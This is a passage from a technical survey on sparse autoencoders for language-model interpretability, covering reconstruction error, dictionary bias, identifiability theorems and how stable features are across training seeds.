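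*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to these atoms, adding a training penalty on those that are active too often. If the underlying signal is dense, it remains in the activations, and the penalty can only move it into the reconstruction error or spread it over sparser atoms.

### What the error could consist of

Rare features that the autoencoder has not learned are the most natural explanation for the part of the error that shrinks as the autoencoder grows. Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the linear and nonlinear error separately. The autoencoder trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and its atoms scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are modest. At the fitted rate, reducing the shrinking part to 1%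 of the variance would take about 47 million atoms.

The linear error that remains at any autoencoder size could come from dense features, but the evidence for this is weak. Engels and colleagues also decoded with *gradient pursuit*, a greedy algorithm that keeps the trained atoms and the number of active atoms per token but searches for better coefficients. This lowered the fitted limit of the total error for large autoencoders from 0.186 to 0.136, and the nonlinear part from 0.122 to 0.117. The linear part, which is the difference, fell from 0.064 to 0.019, so better decoding removed about 70% of what looked like a dense signal. These limits are uncertain because they extrapolate beyond the largest autoencoder.

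Encoder error, by contrast, accounts for little of the unexplained variance, which gradient pursuit reduced by only 3% to 5%. This figure measures the effect on the reconstruction, and the effect on the codes may be larger. In synthetic experiments by Choi and colleagues, better decoding with an accurate dictionary improved the codes considerably.

The nonlinear error is the hardest to interpret. It may contain features that the language model represents nonlinearly. But the autoencoder is also a nonlinear function of x, so wrong atoms and wrong supports produce nonlinear error even if the model's features are all linear. Engels and colleagues consider these autoencoder errors the main source. In their simulation, noise added to the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.90 with the estimated nonlinear error. But the simulation used artificial activations built from a trained autoencoder's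 atoms. When the activations were built from 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions instead, the method failed even without noise, because features missing from the reconstruction also produced nonlinear error. A linear map cannot separate so many overlapping directions.

An autoencoder could explain 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so this error is not simply white noise. If that autoencoder had 16,000 atoms with 60 active, it would capture only about 15% of the variance of white noise in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B. Codes from the previous layer also predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Studies of the model's behaviour have to account for both kinds of error, because both raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

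### How the residue tilts the atoms

Whether the unexplained part distorts the dictionary depends on its correlation with the code. Suppose x = Dz + r, where z contains the correct coefficients of the atoms the autoencoder uses and r is everything else. If the decoder can also add a constant vector, as it can in most autoencoders, the dictionary with the smallest squared error is

D̂ = D + Cov(r, z)·Cov(z)⁻¹,

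where Cov(r, z) contains the covariances between the entries of r and z, and Cov(z) those among the coefficients. Statisticians call the second term *omitted-variable bias*. If r is uncorrelated with the code, the term is zero, and with enough data the atoms are correct however large r is. If r is correlated with the code, more data cannot remove the bias.

For example, suppose the code leaves out an atom d₀ that is active in 60% of the samples that use d₁ and in 30% of the others. If both atoms have coefficient 1 when active and no other atoms matter, the best fit replaces d₁ with d₁ + 0.3d₀, an error of about 17 degrees. Swapping the two percentages changes the best fit to d₁ − 0.3d₀.

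Checking whether the reconstruction error correlates with the code does not detect this bias, because a decoder fully trained with least squares leaves an error x − D̂z that is uncorrelated with the code whether its atoms are right or wrong.

### Too few or too many active atoms

This bias arises because an autoencoder with too small a k has to leave active atoms out of the code. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates it on synthetic data with five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. On average, two features are active at a time, and one feature, f₀, is positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active atoms learned all five features exactly. With an average of 1.8, the atoms for the other four features each acquired a component along f₀, even though training started from the correct dictionary. These components were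 negative when the correlations were negative.

The next experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. When the autoencoder was trained with five active atoms, every atom it learned was wrong. Its mean squared error was still only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the correct atoms and the same number active. With one or two active atoms, the trained autoencoder explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. The common practice of ranking autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary.

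With 18 active atoms, the autoencoder also mixed features, but many of its atoms were correct. A spare active atom allows other dictionaries to fit the data. For instance, d₁ = (d₁ − 0.5d₂) + 0.5d₂, so a dictionary with d₁ − 0.5d₂ in place of d₁ can reproduce every sample exactly by also using d₂.

The true k is unknown for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder. An atom that mixes several features has large inner products even with samples in which it should be inactive. They sort the inner products between a batch of samples and all atoms, and look at the value at a rank somewhat beyond the expected number of active ones. In the larger synthetic test, this value was lowest at the correct k of 11. For Gemma-2-2B, they report that classifiers predicting concepts from a few atoms perform best at the k selected this way. They conclude that most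 autoencoders in common use have too few active atoms.

Recent releases choose k, the number of active atoms, by convention rather than from the data. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for seven language models, uses 50 or 100 active atoms in every layer, although the activations have between 2,048 and 5,120 dimensions. McDougall and colleagues aim for between 10 and 150. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured falls as the number of active atoms rises, as we would expect if some of the error came from coefficients excluded by the choice of k.

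Both synthetic datasets are much easier than language-model activations because they have no noise or tail, and their features are orthogonal and fewer than the dimensions. Results on them show that a low k can distort the atoms by itself, but not how much of the distortion in real autoencoders comes from a low k. For codes with a long tail, a single correct k may not exist.

### Features that shrink or vanish

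Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an autoencoder recovers the true features from data without noise. In their model, each feature is active independently with the same probability. The autoencoder uses one matrix for encoding and decoding, a ReLU activation, and no bias or sparsity penalty. They argue that if the true atoms form pairs of opposites or regular polygons, the best such autoencoder has exactly those atoms. Its code is then ReLU(DᵀDz), which can differ from the true code z even though the atoms are correct.

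The first example from Cui and colleagues has two opposite atoms, d₂ = −d₃. For the true code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first. They call this *feature shrinking*. But the returned code reproduces the data exactly and uses fewer atoms, so no method that searches for sparse codes would select the true code over it.

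In their second example, the three atoms lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. The true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), but the autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), losing two features. The encoder causes part of this loss, since (0.4, 0.2, 0) fits the data exactly and keeps one of the two lost features. Recovering the true code is impossible, however, because the three atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the data unchanged.

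Neither problem occurs when only one atom is active. Cui and colleagues prove that as the features become extremely sparse, the true atoms are optimal and the codes are exact if no two atoms have a positive inner product. They also claim that this solution is unique if the autoencoder has as many atoms as there are features.

The condition on inner products is very restrictive. In n dimensions, at most 2n nonzero vectors can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, and only n mutually orthogonal pairs of opposite vectors reach that limit. Language-model autoencoders typically have many more than 2n atoms, and those in *Qwen-Scope* have at least 16 per dimension.

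Two of the paper's claims are also false as stated. The solution for n orthogonal pairs of opposites is not unique, because any rotated copy of the dictionary also reconstructs all data exactly. In the example with three atoms at 120 degrees, the true atoms are not optimal once the autoencoder has a fourth, because four atoms along the positive and negative coordinate axes reconstruct every vector in the plane. Both counterexamples work only because there is no sparsity penalty, so a ReLU autoencoder with 2n atoms can reproduce any n-dimensional data.

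The paper's experiments support its general conclusion better than its theorems do. With up to 200 features in 20 dimensions, each atom responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser. Cui and colleagues also propose giving some dimensions more weight in the reconstruction loss. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers, but a more interpretable atom is not necessarily closer to a true feature. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives conditions under which the global optima of a broader class of autoencoders recover the true features. These conditions also depend on how sparse the features are.

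### Merging and splitting

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the training objective can favour wrong atoms even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In its model, each feature is a direction with a nonnegative coefficient, and a candidate atom is useful to the extent that the residual's projection onto it exceeds a sparsity threshold.

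The Lasso gives a simple version of this rule. Adding a single atom u to an empty code lowers the objective by ½(u·x − λ)² if u·x exceeds the penalty λ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Let d₁ and d₂ be orthonormal features that are equally common and have coefficient 1 when active, and let λ = 0.5. If d₂ is active in more than about 22% of the samples where d₁ is active, the merged atom (d₁ + d₂)/√2 lowers the objective more on average than d₁ does. An autoencoder with room for only one of these atoms would therefore reach a lower average objective with the merged one, although it matches neither feature.

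The objective alone can cause features to merge or split. Other failures depend on the order in which atoms are learned, since each atom changes the residual left for the next. This can lead to *absorption*, in which a specific atom takes over some of the cases a general one should cover, and to different dictionaries for different random initialisations.

The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its *activation pattern*, the set of samples in which it is active. The atom d₁ + 0.3d₀ from the earlier example has the wrong direction but can be active exactly when d₁ is. The ReLU encoder with a perfect three-atom decoder had the right direction for d₃ but could never activate it. The two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, for example when a single feature dominates whenever an atom is active. An atom whose activations match a concept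 perfectly may therefore be the wrong vector to add to the activations when steering the model.

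## Do the bounds say anything at the scale of language-model sparse autoencoders?

Nelson and colleagues report enough measurements of one autoencoder to evaluate most of the bounds. They trained it on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, which have n = 768 dimensions, using m = 4,096 atoms with k = 40 active, and scaled the activations and atoms to unit length. The standard TopK version had an average squared error of 0.166, so a typical error has length √0.166 ≈ 0.41. If the atoms are nearly orthogonal and we ignore the decoder's constant vector, the code has length √(1 − 0.166) ≈ 0.91, and 40 equal coefficients would each be about 0.14.

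The calculations below use formulas and measurements from the cited papers but do not appear in them. They treat the reconstruction error as noise and assume that the true model has the same n, m and k as the autoencoder.

### Coherence

With 40 active atoms, the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 requires μ to be below 1/79 ≈ 0.013. But 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions cannot all be that close to orthogonal. The limit comes from the Welch bounds, which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies to language-model features. The simplest of them states that the squared inner product averages at least 1/n over all pairs of atoms, including each atom's pairing with itself. Leaving out those self-pairings gives

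μ ≥ √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))) ≈ 0.033.

Even a dictionary that reached this limit would satisfy the coherence condition for at most 15 active atoms. A random dictionary of the same size has a coherence of about 0.19, which is low enough for only three. Satisfying the condition for 40 active atoms would require data with at least 2,474 dimensions.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that its autoencoder satisfies a condition of the form k < c/μ, but does not specify the constant c. In the theorems above, c is about 1/2. For the Pythia autoencoder to satisfy the condition, c would have to exceed 1.3 even if the dictionary had the lowest possible coherence.

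### Restricted isometry

Cai and Zhang guarantee stable ℓ1 minimisation if δ_80 < 0.707. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the standard formula for large random matrices puts the squared singular values between

(1 − √(80/768))² ≈ 0.46 and (1 + √(80/768))² ≈ 1.75.

The deviation from 1 is about 0.75, so a typical set of 80 atoms already violates the condition. The worst of about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets determines δ_80.

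This condition is the t = 2 case of a result by Cai and Zhang, who prove that δ_tk < √((t − 1)/t) is sufficient for any t of at least 4/3. Random atoms do not meet the condition at other values of t either. They come closest at t = 1.8, where a typical set of 72 atoms has a deviation of 0.71, above the limit of 0.67.

The deviation is larger on the upper side (0.75) than on the lower side (0.54). In *Compressed Sensing*, Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010) therefore get tighter results by bounding the two sides separately instead of using a single constant. Only the lower side matters for the sparsest fit. If every set of 80 atoms were as good as a typical random one, σ_80 would be 0.68, and the basic bound 2ε/σ_80 would allow an error of 1.2 in a code of length 0.91.

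Even with orthonormal atoms, the bound would be 2 × 0.41 ≈ 0.81, or 89% of the code's length. At this level of reconstruction error, a worst-case bound on the code is therefore almost useless for any dictionary.

### The tail

Suppose the missing part of the activation comes from the other 4,056 atoms, with coefficients of equal size and random signs. Each coefficient is then about 0.0064. Together they have Euclidean length 0.41, but their absolute values add up to 26, so ‖t‖₁/√k is 4.1. Cai and Zhang's theorem multiplies this term by a factor of at least 2, with equality only when δ_80 = 0. The resulting error bound is therefore at least 8.2, nine times the length of the code.

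If only 40 of those atoms made up the missing part, again with equal coefficients, ‖t‖₁/√k would be 0.41 and the tail term would be at least 0.81. The reconstruction error is the same size in both cases, so it does not determine the bound by itself.

### Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem

For the circle design, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples, or about 10⁹⁸ for each of the design's 4,096 supports. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million activations, which is 125,000 per support if divided evenly. Under the birthday argument, in which another dictionary assigns samples to its supports at random, one true support would still need about 10⁹⁵ samples before 40 of them were likely to share a support in that dictionary.

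Even with unlimited data, the error would be too large for the theorem to apply. Every atom must belong to the same number r of supports, and the number of supports, 4,096r/40, must be a whole number, so r is at least 5 and C₂ is at least 6. For samples of length one, L is at most 1/√40, so C₁ is at least 38. The theorem therefore requires an error below 0.018, and the measured error is 22 times that limit.

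### A theorem about two autoencoders

Theorem 3.6 of Nelson and colleagues is designed for autoencoders. It compares two autoencoders trained on the same distribution, with dictionaries D and D̂ and codes z and ẑ. Unlike Garfinkle and Hillar, they place conditions on both dictionaries:

- **Approximate restricted isometry:** Combine the supports of the codes for any two activations. On this union of at most 80 atoms, the dictionary changes the squared length of a code by at most a fraction δ < 1.
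- **Rich supports:** For every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common. Any two atoms also occur in some pair of disjoint supports.
- **Diverse codes:** The codes on each observed support fill a region of positive volume, with probability density above some positive constant.
- **Bounded data and error:** Every activation has length at most B, and both autoencoders reconstruct it to within ε.

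After matching order and sign, the theorem guarantees

‖d_j − d̂_j‖ ≤ 2ρ and ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k·ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ),

where

ρ = (1 + 2/α)·2√k·ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²),

provided that ρ ≤ √(1 − δ)/4. Both errors go to zero with ε if everything else stays fixed.

The constant ζ measures how diverse the codes are. The proof uses k activations whose codes share a support S in one autoencoder and a support Ŝ in the other. Their codes on S form a matrix whose smallest singular value is at least ζ. Because both autoencoders reconstruct these activations well, the dictionary elements in S and Ŝ must have nearby spans. A small ζ weakens this conclusion, as nearly proportional codes do in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem.

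The proof then takes two supports that share only atom d_j. By restricted isometry, their spans intersect only along d_j, and the angle between them has sine at least α. The two matched supports in the other autoencoder must therefore also share exactly one atom, which must be close to d_j. Because this step needs only two subspaces, the constants do not contain the products of many sines that can enlarge C₂.

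Nelson and colleagues corrected the diversity assumption after the paper's acceptance, when they formalised the proof in the proof assistant Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. The original assumption guaranteed k diverse codes on each support of one autoencoder, but did not guarantee that the other autoencoder would give the k corresponding activations a common support. The corrected version rules out this failure because, when a region of positive volume is divided into finitely many parts, at least one part has positive volume and contains k diverse codes. Lean verifies the error bounds assuming such a group of codes exists, but not the volume argument, which the paper proves conventionally.

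### The constants in Theorem 3.6

With δ = 0.75, the value for a typical set of random atoms, α is 0.515. The condition on ρ is then equivalent to

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√k(α + 2)) ≈ 0.0010·ζ.

Assuming ζ = 1 is generous, since unit-length codes reach it only if all 40 are mutually orthogonal. TopK codes on the same support cannot be orthogonal, because their active coefficients are all positive. Even with ζ = 1, the theorem allows an error of at most 0.0010, and the measured error is 400 times as large. A perfectly conditioned dictionary (δ = 0) would raise the limit to 0.0066.

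The theorem's bound on the codes is also weak when ε is only just small enough. At ε = 0.0010, the theorem guarantees that matched atoms are within 0.25 of each other, but it allows the codes to differ by 6.3. The error would have to be less than 0.00015 to bring this bound below the code's length of 0.91.

The value of ζ that the paper guarantees is below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰, even if the codes fill the largest region its other assumptions allow. Its lemma has to cover every way the second autoencoder could divide the codes among its C(4096,40) ≈ 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports. In the worst case, the part with the most volume contains only 1/(3 × 10⁹⁶) of the region and lies close to a hyperplane. The formula for ζ raises the distance from that hyperplane to the 40th power.

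It is also unclear whether the trained dictionary satisfies the isometry condition for any δ < 1. For each activation, Nelson and colleagues take the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs before sparsification, compute the eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products, and average the squared deviations of these eigenvalues from 1. The result is 0.183 for the TopK autoencoder, compared with 79/768 ≈ 0.103 for random atoms. When the average for a set of 80 atoms is 0.183, the largest deviation of an eigenvalue from 1 could be anywhere between 0.43 and 3.8, so the measurement does not support the paper's claim that the learned dictionaries satisfy the condition.

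Similar atoms also make δ large. The isometry condition combines the supports of two different inputs, so any two atoms in regular use eventually appear in the same union, and δ is at least as large as the coherence of the whole dictionary. This includes closely aligned atoms that are never active for the same input, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out a dictionary can contain without difficulty. If the dictionary has nearly opposite pairs like those in Gemma 2, its coherence is at least 0.9 and the largest permitted error is below 0.0003, even for ζ = 1.

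Real activations may violate the other assumptions too. A single atom active on every token breaks the condition on rich supports. The error bound must also hold for every activation, but 0.41 is only a typical value.

### Random atoms and random noise

The outlook is better if the atoms are random and the noise is independent of them and of the code. For 40 active atoms, Wainwright's threshold for recovering the support with the Lasso is

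2 × 40 × log(4,056) + 41 ≈ 706 dimensions.

The activations have 768 dimensions, which would be enough for up to 43 active atoms. If the noise is spread evenly over all dimensions, its standard deviation in each is σ = 0.41/√768 ≈ 0.015. A coefficient must exceed about σ√(2 log m) ≈ 0.06 to stand out from this noise, and the average coefficient is more than twice that, at 0.14. The earlier lower bound based on Fano's inequality gives 0.056, so no method can reliably find atoms with coefficients much smaller than that. If the support is known, least squares has a typical code error of about 0.095, roughly a tenth of the code's norm.

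However, 768 is only 9% above the threshold, and so close to it the Lasso needs stronger coefficients than 0.06. Wainwright's proof gives the variance of the inner product between an inactive atom and the residual. For unit-length atoms it is

λ²k/(n − k − 1) + σ²(n − k)/n.

The λ² term arises because the Lasso shrinks the active coefficients. The maximum of the 4,056 inner products is usually estimated as √(2 log(m − k)) standard deviations. By that estimate, keeping them all below λ requires λ ≈ 0.20, and the active coefficients must be at least about that large. By a more exact estimate, λ = 0.11 excludes all inactive atoms with probability of about one half. The Lasso would therefore find strong atoms reliably, but 40 equal coefficients of 0.14 would be a borderline case.

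Slightly correlated atoms can also raise the threshold above 768. In Wainwright's theorem for correlated atoms, the number of dimensions needed to guarantee success grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the underlying covariance matrix. If these eigenvalues range only from 0.95 to 1.05, and nothing else changes, the theorem requires about 775 dimensions. The learned atoms overlap considerably more than random ones, as the value of 0.183 shows.

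Real activations probably violate the other assumptions as well, since the reconstruction error does not behave like independent noise and training may make the atoms' directions depend on which features occur together. The threshold also applies to decoding with a known dictionary and does not establish whether training finds that dictionary.

The table compares each requirement with the measured or calculated value. The entries for Theorem 3.6 assume δ = 0.75 and ζ = 1.

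| Guarantee | Requirement | Value for this autoencoder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | μ < 0.013 | At least 0.033 for any dictionary | Fails |
| Restricted isometry, ℓ1 | δ_80 < 0.707 | About 0.75 for a typical random set | Fails |
| Sparsest fit | Bound below code length, 0.91 | 0.81 for orthonormal atoms, 1.2 for typical random atoms | Nearly or fully vacuous |
| ℓ1 with a flat tail | Bound below code length, 0.91 | At least 8.2 | Vacuous |
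| Garfinkle and Hillar, samples | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ | 5 × 10⁸ | Fails |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, error | Below 0.018 at best | 0.41 | Fails |
| Theorem 3.6, error | Below 0.0010 | 0.41 | Fails |
| Lasso, random atoms and noise | At least 706 dimensions | 768 | Holds narrowly |
| Lasso, coefficient size | About 0.06, or 0.2 this close to the threshold | 0.14 on average | Borderline |

### Recovery where the worst-case theorems fail

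All these worst-case theorems give sufficient conditions, so the codes and the dictionary can be stable even when a condition fails. Methods often work well outside these conditions. *Generalized sampling* (2013) describes a simple numerical test showing that restricted isometry does not hold in practice for measurement matrices that combine Fourier sampling with wavelets. It concludes that the condition gives "highly pessimistic estimates" of how many measurements are necessary. *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing* (2014) argues that it is often unrealistic to expect one fixed matrix to allow recovery of every sparse code.

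*A probabilistic and RIPless theory of compressed sensing* (2010) proves that one can accurately recover an individual nearly sparse code from noisy random measurements without restricted isometry, but only if the code does not depend on the measurements. A guarantee for all codes at once would still need restricted isometry or something very close to it.

*Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization* (2008) notes that the Lasso works well in practice even when the number of active atoms far exceeds 1/μ, although most proofs assume that number is only a fraction of 1/μ. For a random dictionary of the size considered here, 1/μ is about 5. The paper's proofs allow more active atoms because they cover almost all sparse codes instead of all. They still need an assumption about coherence, because the Lasso can fail on typical sparse codes if the atoms are too similar.

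Experiments with autoencoders also show that the theorem's coherence condition fails long before high coherence does real damage. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated data from 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. The Welch bound implies that a dictionary of this size can meet the condition for at most nine active atoms, yet all the autoencoders tested performed well when the atoms were independent. When the atoms shared a strong common component, standard autoencoders became severely unstable, and training could leave more than 95% of the dictionary unused.

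Nelson and colleagues ran a noise-free synthetic test with the same n, m and k as for Pythia. With random atoms, their most expressive autoencoder learned almost the same dictionary in every run, with an average cosine of 0.999 between matched atoms. Its squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an error of length 0.03, about 30 times what Theorem 3.6 permits with δ = 0.75 and ζ = 1, so the theorem does not cover even this case.

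The bounds are loose, but better constants alone would not make them useful for the Pythia autoencoder. If the atoms are nearly orthogonal and contribute equally, each accounts for about 0.834/4,096 ≈ 0.0002 of the average squared length. Removing one atom would therefore raise the average squared error only from 0.166 to about 0.1662, so a theorem that covers every dictionary with roughly this average error cannot guarantee that any particular atom is present. A useful guarantee would have to use more information, such as how the error varies across samples or which of the many similarly accurate dictionaries training selects.

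## How stable are sparse autoencoders when they are trained again?

Different dictionaries can be similarly accurate, and chance may affect which one training produces. To measure this effect, one can train again on the same data with a different random seed, which changes the initial weights, and compare the two dictionaries and their codes.

### What agreement between runs can show

If two runs both recover a true atom to within an angle θ, their versions of it are at most 2θ apart. So if an atom's best match in the other run is 46 degrees away (a cosine of about 0.7), either the atom is at least 23 degrees from every true atom, or it is within 23 degrees of a true atom that the other run did not recover that closely.

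Agreement proves less. In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, every run with enough data would learn the same atom, 17 degrees off.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes using agreement between dictionaries as a stand-in for accuracy when the true dictionary is unknown, and reports that agreement was a practical lower bound on accuracy in its synthetic tests. But agreement can exceed accuracy. In a synthetic test in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025), dictionaries from standard autoencoders had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true dictionary.

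Spare atoms have the opposite effect. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 true atoms and trained dictionaries of 160. The best matches to the 80 true atoms had an average cosine of 0.95, but the average cosine between runs was only 0.77, because that average also includes the 80 atoms with no true counterpart of their own. A dictionary can therefore recover the true atoms well even when its overall agreement between runs is low.

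To test stability, the runs must also start from different initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to the makers of Gemma Scope, all its autoencoders started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly come from the initial weights.

### How to measure agreement

Most comparisons match the atoms of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Another rule, which takes less compute, pairs each atom with its closest counterpart, even if several atoms share the same one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that both rules give almost the same matches.

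One can then report the average cosine, or the share of atoms whose match reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. Two unit-length atoms with a cosine of 0.7 are 0.77 apart. This threshold is lenient compared with the stability theorems, although random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach it.

Nelson and colleagues also use the pairing to compare codes. For each activation, they measure overlap as the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. They also compute the Euclidean distance between the two codes, relative to the average code length. With 40 active atoms per run, an overlap of 0.40 means that the runs share about 23 atoms. Two random sets of 40 atoms from a dictionary of 4,096 would share fewer than one on average.

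### Why one paper reports 30% and another 0.80

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired atoms across the two autoencoders, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted an atom as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The autoencoders shared 42% of their atoms. For autoencoders with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

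The share of atoms without a counterpart fell slowly as the number of runs grew. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these atoms were easy to interpret. One, whose assigned partner in another run had a similarity of only 0.10, responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

Song and colleagues instead report an average cosine of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with 16,384 atoms, also on Pythia-160M, and conclude that high consistency is attainable. An average cosine can't be compared directly with a share of pairs above a threshold, but their data allow a rough conversion. About 83% of the matched pairs have a cosine above 0.58, which, with the average of 0.80, implies that between half and 83% exceed 0.7. Requiring the encoder weights to agree as well would lower that share.

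Other choices by Song and colleagues also favour the higher figure. Their dictionary has half as many atoms, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues also tried several training settings and kept the one with the highest agreement. Their short training favours a lower figure, because overlap rises with training time and they used only 500 million tokens.

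The papers also disagree about which architecture is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and its close variant BatchTopK the most consistent of seven types. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty more consistent than TopK at the same sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues agree. Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia-160M. Their ReLU autoencoder also had many rarely active atoms, which lowered its average consistency. It is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

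Song and colleagues explain TopK's consistency with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, which assumes exact reconstruction and a very large number of samples. For their small synthetic test, with 16 atoms and k = 3, the version of the theorem they quote requires 940,800 samples. TopK reached an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true atoms from only 50,000 samples, so the theorem does not explain its success.

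### One dictionary with two codes

Comparing dictionaries is not enough, as Theorem 3.2 of Nelson and colleagues shows. Its proof starts with orthonormal atoms e_1, …, e_k and adds two unit-length atoms in the plane of the last two:

a = (e_(k−1) + κe_k)/√(1 + κ²) and b = (κe_(k−1) + e_k)/√(1 + κ²), with 0 < κ < 1.

All remaining atoms also lie in the span of e_1, …, e_k. Because a and b span the same plane as e_(k−1) and e_k, we can write every reconstruction with either pair. For example, when κ = 0.5, e_(k−1) + e_k equals 0.745(a + b).

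For any continuous encoder, two alternative encoders give the same reconstructions. One writes them with e_1, …, e_k, and the other uses a and b in place of e_{k-1} and e_k. Both are continuous because their codes are linear functions of the reconstruction. Wherever the reconstruction has a component in the plane, the two alternatives activate different atoms, so at least one of them differs from the original encoder.

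The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms span only k dimensions. With k = 40, it could fit 768-dimensional activations well only if the activations lay close to a 40-dimensional subspace. But if a dictionary has four atoms in one plane, no two of them parallel, then any code that uses two of them is ambiguous, whatever the other atoms are.

### Dictionaries and codes in practice

Nelson and colleagues compared four autoencoders with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so one atom can represent both directions along a line. Their iSAE adds a penalty on overlap among atoms likely to be active together. The iSAE-ME variant also has an encoder that revises its code in five steps.

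They trained each type several times on synthetic data with random atoms, on Pythia-160M, and on DINOv2, a vision model. To separate the dictionary from the encoder, they also decoded with orthogonal matching pursuit on the learned dictionaries. The table gives the squared error and the agreement between runs.

| Data | Autoencoder | Squared error | Dictionary cosine | Overlap, encoder | Overlap, matching pursuit | Code distance, encoder |
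|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.882 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.557 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.558 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.020 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 |
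| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.372 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.451 |

In the synthetic data, the true coefficients take both signs, which puts TopK at a disadvantage because it would need 8,192 atoms to represent both directions of every true atom. AbsTopK learned almost the same dictionary each time, but its encoder consistently recovered only about 26 of 40 active atoms, while matching pursuit reached 38. The encoder limited consistency here, and the five-step encoder removed that limit. In a harder version with clustered true atoms, iSAE-ME still reached a dictionary cosine of 0.93 and an overlap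 of 0.87.

On real activations, the five-step encoder again had the lowest error of the four, but also the lowest dictionary cosine and overlap. AbsTopK had the highest dictionary cosine in both models, but a larger error than TopK. No variant beat TopK on all three of error, dictionary cosine and overlap, although iSAE-ME's codes on Pythia were closer between runs than TopK's when measured by distance. Theorem 3.6 does not rule out these results, because it gives only an upper bound and the reconstruction error is far outside the range it covers. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle.

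Matching pursuit was less consistent than the trained encoder on real data, even though Nelson and colleagues call it an oracle. Matching pursuit is greedy, so when atoms are similar, a small difference between two dictionaries can abruptly change which atoms it picks. The encoder's greater consistency does not show that its codes are more accurate.

On Pythia, iSAE's penalty slightly lowered the dictionary cosine compared with AbsTopK but raised the overlap for matching pursuit from 0.40 to 0.47. A better-conditioned dictionary can therefore give more consistent codes even if its atoms are less consistent.

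The runs probably disagree mostly about atoms with small coefficients. Two TopK codes on Pythia that share 23 of their 40 atoms would differ by 0.92 times the norm of a code if all the coefficients were equal, but the measured difference was 0.49 times the norm. Noise also displaces atoms with small coefficients most easily when the dictionary is known.

### Unstable atoms in a shared subspace

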